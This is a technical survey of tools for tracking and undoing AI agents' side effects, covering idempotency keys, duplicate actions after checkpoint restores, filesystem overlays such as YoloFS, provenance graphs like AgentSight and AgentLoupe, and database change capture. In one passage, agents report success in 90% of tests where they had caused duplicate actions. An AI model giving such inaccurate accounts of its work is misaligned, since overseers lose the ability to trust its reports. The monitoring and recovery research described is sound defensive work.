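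An idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a request, works better. The service performs at most one action per key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original outcome. When Li made every service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of tests without being told to, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. With the same long delays, 92% of tests succeeded with the action performed exactly once, in under a simulated minute on average. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

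Many services don't accept keys, and then it can be better to ask a person. In Li's tests, frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-repeatable actions when they could look up the outcome, but only 13% when they couldn't. They trusted the lookup even though it was sometimes out of date, whereas without it they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. The agents reported success in 90% of the tests where they had caused a duplicate, so their reports were little help in finding duplicates.

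### Duplicates after a restore

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can defeat idempotency keys, because the model may write the request again with a new key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number, the bank treats it as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000. In the paper's test, which used Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank, all 10 restores led to a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

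They also collected at least 45 reports of problems with tool side effects across 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, a workflow tool. User reports don't show how common the problem is, but *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) reproduced some of it in controlled tests of five frameworks. After a forced shutdown, LangGraph repeated work that it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI repeated completed steps after restoring a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation. When several processes responded at once to the same request for human approval in LangGraph, the approved action usually ran once for each process.

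*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes making the key by hashing the agent's identifier, the action's type and contents, and a rounded time. Two identical requests then get the same key if they fall in the same time period. But if the model rewords a message after a restore, the hash changes and the customer gets both versions.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the new call means the same thing as an old one, the agent gets the recorded response and the call doesn't run again. If it differs, for instance because a payment has a different recipient, the system blocks it until somebody explicitly approves a new branch. They haven't built this, and the second model could misjudge a call. It would also work only if a rewind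 never deleted log entries.

The minimal log entry therefore needs an idempotency key, which the harness should create before the first attempt and reuse for every retry. The result field also needs an "unknown" value, which Nakajima includes alongside "committed" and "failed". The harness should record a timeout as "unknown" until a later check or a person determines the outcome. An action marked "failed" may still have changed something, since a service can complete part of a batch before it reports an error.

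## Recording what shell commands did to files

To fill in the object field of the minimal log entry for "make clean-data", the harness has to identify the four files the command changed. Several methods can supply the names, but fewer also keep the files' old contents.

### Why the command text isn't enough

Even a command that names its files can have effects that its text doesn't show. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes a script that sorts photos into folders by year. For each photo it runs "mv $f $year", where $f is the photo's name and $year is, say, 2022. If a folder called 2022 exists, the command moves the photo into it. Otherwise, the same command renames the photo to "2022", and the next photo from that year overwrites it.

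A harness could guess from a command's text whether it changes files. Varun (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, tested a published rule that looks for fixed strings such as "python -c". Of 30 shell commands, 21 changed a source file, and the rule caught only 6 of those. It doesn't match "python3 -c", for instance, or a command that copies one file over another. The rule also flagged 3 of the 9 commands that left the source code unchanged, because those 3 rewrote a file with the contents it already had.

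An error code is no more reliable, because one kind of command in the test changed a file and then exited with an error. Varun deliberately chose awkward commands, so 6 out of 21 isn't a typical success rate. But comparing hashes of the files before and after each action was correct for all 30 commands and for 9 calls to an editing tool.

### OPENDEV's operation log

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent that logs each file its tools create, modify or delete. Each record contains the type of operation, the path, the time, an identifier and the file's previous contents. The undo command reverses the latest recorded operation by deleting the file if the agent created it, or restoring its previous contents if the agent modified or deleted it.

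This is close to the minimal log entry, but OPENDEV's design is meant for quick corrections, not investigations. Undo works from a list in memory that holds 50 operations and drops the oldest when it is full. The harness also writes the records to disk, but the agent keeps working if a write fails.

Like Claude Code's rewind feature, the log does not record what shell commands do. The paper's example is "npm install", which installs JavaScript packages and can modify a file that lists their exact versions.

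OPENDEV therefore also uses Git to save a snapshot of the project folder at each step that modifies files. It stores these snapshots in a separate "shadow" repository, so saving them doesn't change the user's own Git history. Git stores identical contents only once, so a snapshot takes little extra space if few files have changed.

The shadow repository would have had copies of the customer company's three export files if they were untracked only because nobody had added them to version control. But projects often have a .gitignore file, which lists files for Git to skip, and OPENDEV copies that list so that it doesn't save build output. If the list included the exports folder, the shadow repository would have skipped those files too.

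As with other snapshots, undoing this way can erase a colleague's later edits, because OPENDEV restores the files that differ from the snapshot.

### What other methods would have recorded

The table shows what several methods would have kept if they had been running during "make clean-data".

| Method | Record of the command | Old contents |
|---|---|---|
| Log of editing tools | Nothing | No |
| Hashes before and after | The names of the four files | No |
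| Snapshot repository | The names and both versions | Yes, except for ignored files |
| System-call trace | Each file opened or deleted, in order | No |
| Overlay | The new config.yaml and three deletion markers | Yes, until someone applies the changes |
| Inverse overlay | The old versions of all four files | Yes, until someone discards them |

Comparing a folder before and after a command is the simplest approach, but the harness has to scan the whole folder each time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this adds a lot of overhead when there are many large files. It also notes that Git doesn't track files outside the repository, and that an agent can delete Git's history because it is stored in an ordinary folder.

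Comparing a folder before and after a command misses anything temporary. If the command creates a file, uploads it and deletes it, the folder looks the same both times. The comparison also doesn't show who made a change, so a colleague's edit during a long command looks like the agent's.

Tracing system calls gives more detail. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file. On Linux, strace can log the calls made by a command and every program it starts. For "make clean-data", the log would show three deletions and the opening of config.yaml for writing.

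*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a tool called "try" that can use strace to record when a program opens a file. To save time, it doesn't record each read or write that follows. It does record failed attempts to open a file that doesn't exist, because the file's absence may change what the program does. Other tracers work inside the operating system's kernel and can link each effect to the model request behind it.

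File-event notification is a lighter alternative, in which the operating system notifies a monitoring program when something in a folder changes. Linux's inotify reports the file's name and the kind of event, but not which process caused it, and it can lose events when too many arrive at once.

Neither traces nor notifications contain a file's old contents, and by the time the monitoring program is notified of a deletion, the file is gone. The filesystem is a good place to save a copy before a change, because every program has to go through it.

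### Running the command on an overlay

To use "try", a person puts it in front of another command, as in "try make clean-data". The tool relies on OverlayFS, a part of Linux that makes two folders look like one. The lower folder contains the real files, which the command can read but not change. The upper folder starts empty and receives all the changes. If the command modifies config.yaml, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper folder and changes the copy. If the command deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper folder, which hides the real file.

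After "try make clean-data", the upper folder would contain the new config.yaml and three whiteouts, and all four original files would be intact. "Try" lists the changes and lets the user choose whether to apply them. The company could accept the new configuration and reject the deletions. Applying only some changes can leave an inconsistent result, such as a new file without the folder it belongs in, and "try" warns the user when this happens.

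Lamprou and colleagues tested five scripts that ChatGPT wrote for jobs such as compressing or searching thousands of files. The scripts took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under "try" as without it. A command that did almost nothing took 165 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent setting up and removing the overlay. That is short compared with the seconds an agent often waits for its model.

ShellVis shows the effects of each line of a script while a programmer writes it. It uses two overlays because a single one can't show which line made a change. Each command writes to the top overlay. When the command finishes, ShellVis lists the changes, moves them to the overlay below and empties the top one for the next command. A harness could do the same after every tool call to get a separate change set for each.

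The ShellVis prototype also shows how commands can bypass an overlay. It runs on macOS, where Horowitz and Heer couldn't get the system to treat the overlay as the whole disk. A command that used a relative path, such as "photos/1.jpg", stayed inside the overlay, but one that used a file's full path reached the real file.

The main weakness of overlays for undoing an agent's mistakes is that someone has to find the problem before applying the changes. Until someone applies them, programs outside the overlay can't read the agent's work. After that, the old versions are gone, as they are once CoAgent clears its temporary folder. In the customer merge, an employee would probably have approved the changes that evening and lost the exports.

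A harness could avoid this by copying the old files to its backup store just before it applies the changes. The upper folder shows exactly what to copy.

### Changing the real files and keeping the old versions

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this into the filesystem. NaSh is a design for a command shell that takes instructions in plain English and has a language model write the code. Its "inverse overlay" applies changes directly to the real files and puts the old versions in a separate layer for each command. After "make clean-data", that command's layer would contain the three exports and the old config.yaml.

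Other programs would see the changes immediately, and the company could still undo them the next morning. Ordinary overlays get slower as they pile up, because the system may have to search several of them to find a file. Inverse overlays don't have this problem because the current files are always in their normal place. The old versions take up disk space, so NaSh could discard the oldest layers when space runs low.

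NaSh is meant to let users undo one command while keeping the changes made by later ones, or restore only some of the files a command changed. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number, which would reveal later edits much as an after-image hash does. NaSh could then prompt the user before overwriting those edits.

Version numbers can't catch every conflict. Suppose one command installs a software package and a later command installs a second package that depends on it. Undoing only the first command breaks the second package, even if the two commands changed different files. Detecting such a conflict would require a record of which files each program read, as well as hints from the programs.

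Inverse overlays seem better suited than ordinary ones to mistakes that people discover late. However, NaSh is a proposal, and Gyawali and colleagues report no measurements.

### How YoloFS records changes

After studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits on top of the whole existing one. Like an overlay, it holds back the agent's changes until the user approves them and commits them to the real files. The agent can't commit its own changes. Its commands run inside YoloFS, so they can't bypass it by using a full path.

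YoloFS has three main parts:

- The **flat file store** is a folder that holds the contents of each new or changed file under a number.
- The **override tree** is a map, kept in memory, from each changed path to its current contents. These can be a numbered file in the store, a file in the original filesystem (possibly under another name) or nothing, if the agent deleted the file.
- The **journal** is an append-only file that gains a record whenever the override tree changes.

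Because YoloFS stores names separately from contents, it only has to change the map when an agent renames a 2 GB file. OverlayFS first copies all 2 GB to the upper folder.

The journal has three kinds of record for changes. A "stage" record links a path to a numbered file, a "delete" record marks a path as empty, and a "rename" record moves contents from one path to another. Each record also contains the path's previous backing (where its contents were before the change).

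Zhong and colleagues give an example with six system calls. At the start, folder "a" contains three files called x, y and z.

| System call | Journal record | Previous backing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open a/x and empty it | Stage a/x as file 1 | Original a/x |
| 2. Write new text to a/x | None | – |
| 3. Delete a/y | Delete a/y | Original a/y |
| 4. Rename a/x to a/y | Rename a/x to a/y | a/x: file 1; a/y: nothing |
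| 5. Create folder c | Stage c as file 2 | Nothing |
| 6. Rename folder a to c/b | Rename a to c/b | a: original folder a; c/b: nothing |

The second call has no record because file 1 is already in the store, so writing to it doesn't change the map. Afterwards, the agent sees a folder c/b containing y and z. The new y holds the text that the agent wrote to x, and z is the original file, which YoloFS never had to copy. A before-and-after comparison would show that three files had disappeared from "a" and two had appeared in c/b, but not that the new y used to be x.

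The last column contains enough information to undo everything by working backwards:

1. Rename c/b back to "a".
2. Remove folder c.
3. Rename a/y back to a/x, which leaves a/y empty.
4. Point a/y to the original a/y.
5. Point a/x to the original a/x.

YoloFS doesn't undo changes this way. It rejects a whole session by clearing the map, the store and the journal, and the original files are still there.

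Like the before-image reference in the minimal log entry, a previous backing refers to the old contents instead of containing a copy. It works only while the originals exist, and committing replaces or deletes them, so YoloFS has the same weakness as "try". If an employee had committed the agent's session that evening, a record of the deletions would point to three exports that no longer existed. The harness would also need to copy the originals before the commit here.

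### Snapshot markers

By default, YoloFS adds a snapshot marker to the journal after each command, so the records between consecutive markers show what one command changed. "make clean-data" would produce three delete records and a stage record for config.yaml. Many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it over the old one. If config.yaml were saved this way, the journal would also contain a rename record, whose previous backing would lead to the original config.yaml.

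The markers also preserve versions from the middle of a session. If one command changes config.yaml and a later command opens it for writing, YoloFS first makes a new numbered copy, so the store keeps the earlier version.

An agent that finds a mistake can go back to an earlier marker. YoloFS rebuilds the map by replaying the records that led to that point, then adds a "travel" marker to the journal. As in L3M, the abandoned steps stay visible, and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake. Some other filesystems with snapshots, such as ZFS, discard everything after the snapshot when they roll back, including the evidence of what went wrong.

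### Testing YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice damage if it could see which files had changed. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did something destructive, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could read, while others were compiled programs.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command but no instruction to look for damage. In 8 tasks, it noticed the damage and restored the previous snapshot. In the other 3, it accepted the changes, but YoloFS was still holding them for the user to review, so the original files were safe in all 11.

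In all three failures, the changes looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The other two overwrote configuration files. An agent might therefore have questioned the loss of the three exports but accepted the new config.yaml, and even the deletions could look reasonable for a command called "clean-data".

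These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. A list from a large project could be too long for anyone to check properly. Lamprou and colleagues found that the number of changes can overwhelm users of "try", and they added an option that has a language model summarise the changes.

The second test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. It measured how often the agent had to stop and wait for the user.

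| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS can let the agent change project files without asking because the user can reject the changes later. It asks about files outside the project because the user can't undo the agent reading a secret. The journal records each request that YoloFS blocks or asks about, but not reads that the rules already allow. The test program approved every request automatically, so the results don't show whether people would make good decisions about them.

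YoloFS also had little effect on speed when Zhong and colleagues read and wrote a 1 GB file. It was within 2% of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, in every test, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. But the file was already in the store, so the tests didn't include the copy that YoloFS makes when an agent first opens a file for writing. YoloFS would have to copy all of a 2 GB export even if the agent changed only one line.

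Taking more snapshots didn't slow down reading or creating files in YoloFS, but OverlayFS got slower and failed at about 50 snapshots. In a more realistic test that included building the Linux kernel and applying a series of patches, YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### What file capture misses

In the customer merge, only 5 of the 70 changes were to the project's files. The rest were in the database, the storage bucket and customers' inboxes.

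**Network calls.** If the instructions for "make clean-data" had also sent a storage service a request to delete old files, even a perfect record of the local disk wouldn't show it. NaSh would block network access unless the user allowed it. MIT CSAIL's *Mbox*, an earlier sandbox, lists the files a program changed and the network addresses it contacted. The addresses show an investigator where to look next, but not what happened on the remote machines.

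An agent can log in to another machine and delete files there. The local record may show that a login program ran, but recording the deletions requires separate capture on the other machine. A database server that was already running on the agent's own machine also needs separate capture, because it writes to its files from outside the agent's sandbox.

**Running processes.** A command can stop a program or change a setting that exists only in memory. Even when the change came from a file, restoring the file may not be enough. A web server that has already loaded the new config.yaml may keep using those settings until someone restarts it. Linux also presents some system settings as files, under /proc and /sys. Gyawali and colleagues note that writing to these through an ordinary overlay doesn't affect the system, so a command that depends on such a change may not work properly in the sandbox.

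**Concurrent writers.** Suppose one command starts a background job and finishes, and the job deletes a file while the next command is running. Horowitz and Heer warn that ShellVis may attribute such a change to the wrong command, because it attributes everything in the top overlay to the command that just finished. YoloFS could make the same mistake, since its change records don't include the process responsible. Horowitz and Heer suggest using tools that trace individual processes, which would show that the background job deleted the file.

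## Linking effects to their cause with provenance graphs

Tracing individual processes could show that a background job deleted a file, but an investigator would still need to know which tool call started the job and what somebody had asked the agent to do. A provenance graph records these connections. Its nodes are things such as files, processes and people, and its edges are relations such as "read", "wrote" and "started". Someone who finds a damaged file can follow the edges back to the cause.

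### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general vocabulary for these graphs, with three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as a program run. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, an organisation or software, so both the AI agent and the sales team count as agents in the customer merge.

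| Relation | What it connects | Example from the customer merge |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it began to use | "make clean-data" → old config.yaml |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | New config.yaml → "make clean-data" |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier one that it came from | New config.yaml → old config.yaml |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to an agent responsible for it | "make clean-data" → AI agent |
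| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent to the agent it was working for | AI agent → sales team |

The examples in the last column form a small PROV graph. Every arrow points from an effect towards its cause, so an investigator can trace the new config.yaml back to the command, then to the AI agent and the sales team. The three deleted exports have no new version to start from. For these, PROV has the wasInvalidatedBy relation, which connects an entity to the activity that ended its existence.

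The old and new config.yaml are separate entities even though they have the same name. In W3C's example, somebody drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the car in Boston can be one entity and the car in Cambridge another. If the graph had only one node for config.yaml, it wouldn't show which version a program had read.

Derivation is harder to establish than use. W3C points out that an artist may mix a paint and never put it on the canvas, so a painting doesn't derive from everything the artist used. Similarly, "make clean-data" might read the old config.yaml and change one line, or it might read the old file to check a version number and then write a new file from a template. A log of reads and writes could look the same in both cases.

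### Adding prompts and responses

A graph that stops at "AI agent" doesn't show what the model was told or how it responded. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds node types for prompts and responses. Each request to a model is an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response. Each tool call is another activity, and PROV's wasInformedBy relation connects it to the model request behind it. An investigator can then trace the new config.yaml back to the tool call, and then to the prompt and response.

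Developers capture this information by adding a line of code to each MCP tool and putting a wrapper around the model. Souza and colleagues demonstrated their system on a workflow that imitates one for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent chooses how to print each layer using simulation scores and its own earlier decisions, so one bad choice can affect every later layer. If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, a backward query finds the prompt, response, scores and original sensor data behind it, and a forward query finds the later decisions it influenced.

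Souza and colleagues demonstrate that these queries are possible, but they don't measure how complete the graph is. For a shell tool, the extra line of code would capture the command string "make clean-data" and its output, but not the names of the four files.

### What PROV can't express

Suppose the agent searched the customer table, found two customers with the same phone number and merged their records, but they were a mother and daughter who shared a phone. The search result led to the merge without justifying it. PROV can record that the merge used the search result, but it has no relation for recording whether the result was good evidence.

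*From Agent Traces to Trust* proposes nine relations for agent runs. "Use", "generate" and "derive" come unchanged from PROV. "Support" and "contradict" have no PROV counterpart, because they compare the contents of two things, while PROV records how things came about. The other four are stronger versions of PROV relations:

| Proposed relation | Closest PROV relation | What the proposed relation means |
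|---|---|---|
| Depend on | used | The step would have gone differently without this input |
| Trigger | wasInformedBy | The step would not have happened at all without this |
| Invalidate | wasInvalidatedBy | The item still exists, but nobody should rely on it |
| Update | wasRevisionOf | The new item replaces the old one in the same location |

More detailed logging wouldn't supply all of these. A harness can log that it gave the model ten search results, but finding out which of them mattered means rerunning the step without some of them or tracking how information flowed through it. A person or another model has to judge whether a result supports the merge. The agent can also give its reasons, but the survey treats these as the weakest kind of link, since a model may cite a source it didn't use or act on one it never mentions.

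These gaps matter more for deciding who or what was at fault than for undoing the changes. Undoing them mainly requires knowing what each step used, produced and replaced, which a system can usually log.

### Building a graph from system calls

Nobody can add PROV records to every program that a shell command might start. Whole-system provenance removes that need by having the operating system record what all processes do. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes an early example, BackTracker, which was designed to work out how someone had broken into a computer.

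BackTracker adds an edge when a system call lets one object affect another. The edge goes from process to file for a write, from file to process for a read, and from parent to child when one process starts another. These edges run from cause to effect, whereas PROV's run from effect to cause.

Here is a simplified log of "make clean-data", followed by two later events:

| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
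| 1 | The harness starts a shell | Harness → shell |
| 2 | The shell starts "make" | Shell → make |
| 3 | "Make" reads its instructions from a file called Makefile | Makefile → make |
| 4 | "Make" writes config.yaml | make → config.yaml |
| 5 | A colleague edits Makefile | Editor → Makefile |
| 6 | A web server loads config.yaml | config.yaml → web server |

At time 7, somebody notices that config.yaml is wrong. BackTracker starts a graph with config.yaml, gives it a time limit of 7, and reads the log backwards:

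1. The events at times 6 and 5 affected the web server and Makefile. Neither is in the graph yet, so BackTracker skips both events.
2. The event at time 4 affected config.yaml before its limit of 7. BackTracker adds "make" to the graph, with a limit of 4.
3. The event at time 3 affected "make" before its limit of 4. BackTracker adds Makefile, with a limit of 3.
4. The events at times 2 and 1 add the shell and the harness.

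The graph excludes the colleague's edit because `make` had read Makefile before the edit. Without the time limits, the colleague would appear to have contributed to the problem.

*Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues) added forward queries, which use the same log to find everything an object went on to affect. Starting from the shell at time 1, a forward query finds "make", config.yaml and the web server. The company would then know it had to restart the web server as well as restore the file. The paper also connected processes on different computers by matching the network packets one sent with those another received. This works only if the company controls both machines, which rules out most hosted services.

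In one of King and Chen's tests, a day's log contained about 155,000 objects and 1.2 million events. The backward query cut this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, and filtering left 24 objects and 28 events. One filter hides files that were read but not changed during the period. Another ignores files that connect almost everything, such as the shell's history file. New shells read this file and old ones often write to it, so each shell appears to depend on all the earlier ones. Ignoring such files can hide a link that matters, so King and Chen expect an administrator to run the query several times with different filters.

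Logging slowed a demanding workload by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of data a day. The tested version also did not record deletions or renames, so it would have missed the three exports.

### From BackTracker to CamFlow

*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a storage system with built-in provenance tracking. In the paper's example, the command "sort a > b" sorts the lines of file a and puts the result in file b. PASS's record for b includes the command, the program, the input file, the environment settings and the operating system version. Because the sort order depends on a language setting, a user could check this record to find out why the same command had sorted the same file differently on another day.

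The developers of PASS stopped maintaining it because they couldn't keep up with new versions of Linux. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement called CamFlow, which uses Linux's existing security hooks, the points in the kernel where security software can allow or block an action. CamFlow's hook runs last, so it doesn't record actions that other security software has blocked. CamFlow's records follow the PROV model.

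Whenever information flows into a file or process, CamFlow adds a new version of it to the provenance graph. If a program reads config.yaml and then writes to it, the graph links the old version of the file to the program and the program to the new version. With a single node for the file, the file would be both a cause and an effect of the program's actions, and a query could loop.

### Dependency explosion

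The operating system can record what a process reads and writes, but not how the program combines its inputs. A whole-system graph therefore has to treat each output as depending on every earlier input. This does little harm for a short command such as "sort". But suppose a harness runs all day, reads 100 files and then writes 10, each based on only one of the files it read. The graph implies 1,000 dependencies (100 × 10), but only 10 are real. This problem is called dependency explosion.

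Some links are real but useless. When Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues sorted a file, PASS listed the program that attaches disks to the computer among the sorted file's ancestors, because a standard Linux library had read the list of attached disks, which that program updates. PASS has a tool for removing such files from the history.

Long-running servers cause more trouble because, as King and colleagues note, what a process does next depends on every request it has handled so far. The agent's merge, the colleague's two edits and the new customer's sign-up might all go through the same database process, which writes them to the same few files. A graph of system calls then couldn't separate the agent's 52 rows from the others. Requests are easier to separate when a service starts a new process for each one. CamFlow also lets a program add its own, more detailed records to the graph.

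The harness is a long-running process too. It may handle 50 user requests in a day, and its messages to and from the model are encrypted. A backward query from config.yaml would reach the harness but couldn't show which request the agent was working on.

### AgentSight: matching responses to actions

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records model traffic and system calls together. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs read the harness's messages at the functions that encrypt and decrypt them. Others record when processes start, open files or connect to the network. Developers don't need to change the harness.

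AgentSight uses three kinds of evidence to match each model response with the actions it caused:

- **Process ancestry:** the process that acted is a descendant of the harness.
- **Timing:** the action came soon after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model responds with "make clean-data", and 200 milliseconds later a descendant of the harness starts "make" with the argument "clean-data". The process's ancestry, timing and argument all link it to that response. Ten seconds later, "make" opens config.yaml. The time window has passed and the response didn't mention that file, but ancestry should still be enough to link the file access to the response, because AgentSight has already matched the process that opened the file.

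AgentSight increased the time Claude Code took on three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. In one case study, it condensed 521 recorded events to 37, which a second model reviewed. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight matches an action to the wrong response.

### AgentLoupe: tracing a scheduled job

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a job that compresses old log files every night. The agent writes a script, adds a line to the schedule file for cron, the Linux job scheduler, and exits. At 2 a.m., cron runs the script. In the morning, a colleague can't find app.log because it is now called app.log.gz.

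AgentSight wouldn't connect the missing file to the developer's request. Cron was already running before the agent started, so the script's process isn't a descendant of the harness, and the script ran hours after the time window closed. A whole-system graph can trace the script further back through the schedule file. King and colleagues used this kind of link to connect a night-time job to the login session that scheduled it. But the graph would still stop at the harness and not reach the developer's request.

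Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, combine the two approaches. AgentLoupe reads model traffic much as AgentSight does, but it gives each new prompt a numbered label and passes the label on to the processes, files and network connections that the agent's work affects. If the developer's request gets label 7, the label spreads as follows:

1. The harness sends the request to the model, and AgentLoupe puts label 7 on the part of the harness that sent it.
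2. The harness starts a shell, which inherits the label.
3. The shell writes the script and the schedule file, and AgentLoupe labels both.
4. At 2 a.m., cron opens the schedule file and picks up the label. The process that runs the script gets it too.
5. That process writes app.log.gz, which also gets label 7.

An investigator can look up the label on app.log.gz and read the developer's request.

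Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on a scheduled job that an agent had installed. The test produced 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model, and AgentLoupe's labels connected the job's later actions to the original request. In another test, the labels connected two separate sessions through an instruction file that one session wrote and the other read.

Carrying the labels takes extra time. Bao and colleagues ran both tools on the same machine, with five runs per task:

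| Added running time | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Labels can also spread too far. In step 4, cron picked up label 7, so a job it later starts for somebody else could inherit the label and appear to come from the developer's request. To limit this, AgentLoupe always gives a new prompt a new label, and it doesn't let a label replace a newer one or one from a different session. When it blocks a label, it logs the possible link so an investigator can check it.

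Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones, and they say dependency explosion is still a risk. An investigator should therefore treat a shared label as a lead and confirm the link, for example by reading the script.

AgentLoupe might also have missed the loss of the three exports, because the system calls that Bao and colleagues list include opening and writing files but not deleting or renaming them. It keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, and Bao and colleagues don't describe restoring them after a restart. A scheduled job can easily outlast several restarts, so the labels might be lost while it is still in place.

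### Finding the old contents

A provenance graph shows an investigator what to examine, but restoring config.yaml still requires a saved copy because the graph doesn't contain the file's old contents. CamFlow's record of a write includes the process, the file, the time and the position in the file, but not the text that the process wrote or replaced. PASS's record for file b describes where the new contents came from, but not what b contained before the command.

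Provenance can sometimes help recreate a lost file. PASS can turn a file's history into a script that produces the file again, and its early users liked this feature most. If a program had created the three exports from the customer table, the company could run that program again with the same settings. But the program would export the current table, including the agent's merges. To get the lost files back exactly, the company would also need the table as it was when the program first ran.

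The graph is more useful for repairs if it identifies versions the same way the action log does. The minimal log entry already includes a hash of each object's old version and a reference to the saved copy. If the graph's node for the old config.yaml has the same hash, an investigator who reaches that node can look up the hash in the log to find the saved copy.

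## Recovering the old values of database rows

The customer merge updated 40 database rows and deleted 12. Tools that capture file changes can't restore only those rows, because the database server writes everybody's changes to the same few files. But the server also writes each change to a transaction log before it alters the table on disk. Change data capture (CDC) reads that log to get each inserted, updated or deleted row. The log contains the old values only if the server was already set to record them when the merge ran.

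### From the transaction log to row events

In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, CDC works in three steps:

1. The database adds each change to its log, in a format designed for crash recovery.
2. A decoder turns the log entries into row events, using the table definitions from the time of the change. If a transaction rolls back, its row changes never appear in the stream.
3. A program outside the database reads the events through a replication slot, which keeps track of how far the program has got.

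Debezium is a common choice for the third step. As Red Hat's *Debezium connector for PostgreSQL* explains, it copies the existing tables when it first connects, then streams every committed row change. Conduktor's *From PostgreSQL to a Kafka topic* shows a sample event. For one of the 40 merged customers, the main parts could look like this:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| before | The old row | Row 1042, status "trial" |
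| after | The new row | Row 1042, status "merged" |
| op | The operation: "c" for create, "u" for update, "d" for delete | u |
| txId | The transaction's number | 7731 |
| lsn | The position in the log | 24023128 |

An event has no "before" if the row is new and no "after" if the row was deleted. If the agent's call ran as one transaction, all 52 events have the transaction number 7731, and their positions show the order of the changes.

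Williams (2025), in *Best Tool for PostgreSQL Auditing and Storing Audit Logs Separately*, points out that an audit log has to show whether each transaction committed. A list of SQL commands may include changes that the database later rolled back, and a repair program could then try to reverse them.

### Settings that decide whether old values exist

PostgreSQL's per-table REPLICA IDENTITY setting controls how much of the old row goes into the log. MySQL has a similar setting, binlog_row_image. The table draws on PostgreSQL's documentation and MySQL's *Binary Logging Options and Variables*.

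| Setting | Old values after an update | Old values after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL DEFAULT | None, unless the primary key changed | Primary key |
| PostgreSQL USING INDEX | None, unless an indexed column changed | Columns in the chosen index |
| PostgreSQL FULL | All columns | All columns |
| PostgreSQL NOTHING | None | None |
| MySQL full (the default) | All columns | All columns |
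| MySQL noblob | All except long text and binary columns | All except long text and binary columns |
| MySQL minimal | Primary key | Primary key |

With PostgreSQL's default setting, the company would learn which 52 rows the agent changed but not how to restore them. An update event would contain the new status, "merged", and a deletion event would contain only a customer number. Debezium's *Clarify presence of old values when not using REPLICA IDENTITY FULL* explains that an update event doesn't include the old key if the update didn't change it. The row is still identifiable because the new row contains the same key.

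An administrator can fix this in advance with "ALTER TABLE customers REPLICA IDENTITY FULL". This setting roughly doubles the size of the log record for each update, according to AWS's *Avoiding performance issues with REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in RDS for PostgreSQL*. The company could limit the log's growth by using FULL only for tables that agents may change.

Switching to FULL after an incident can't add the missing old values to events already in the log. In *Logical replication row filter loses unchanged toasted columns*, Kato, Kuroda and Sontakke discuss a related PostgreSQL problem in which an event lacks a value that its reader needs. To recover the old values, the company could restore a backup to a separate server and replay the archived log up to just before transaction 7731. The restored database would contain the 52 old rows, and the company could use the event stream to identify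 which ones to copy.

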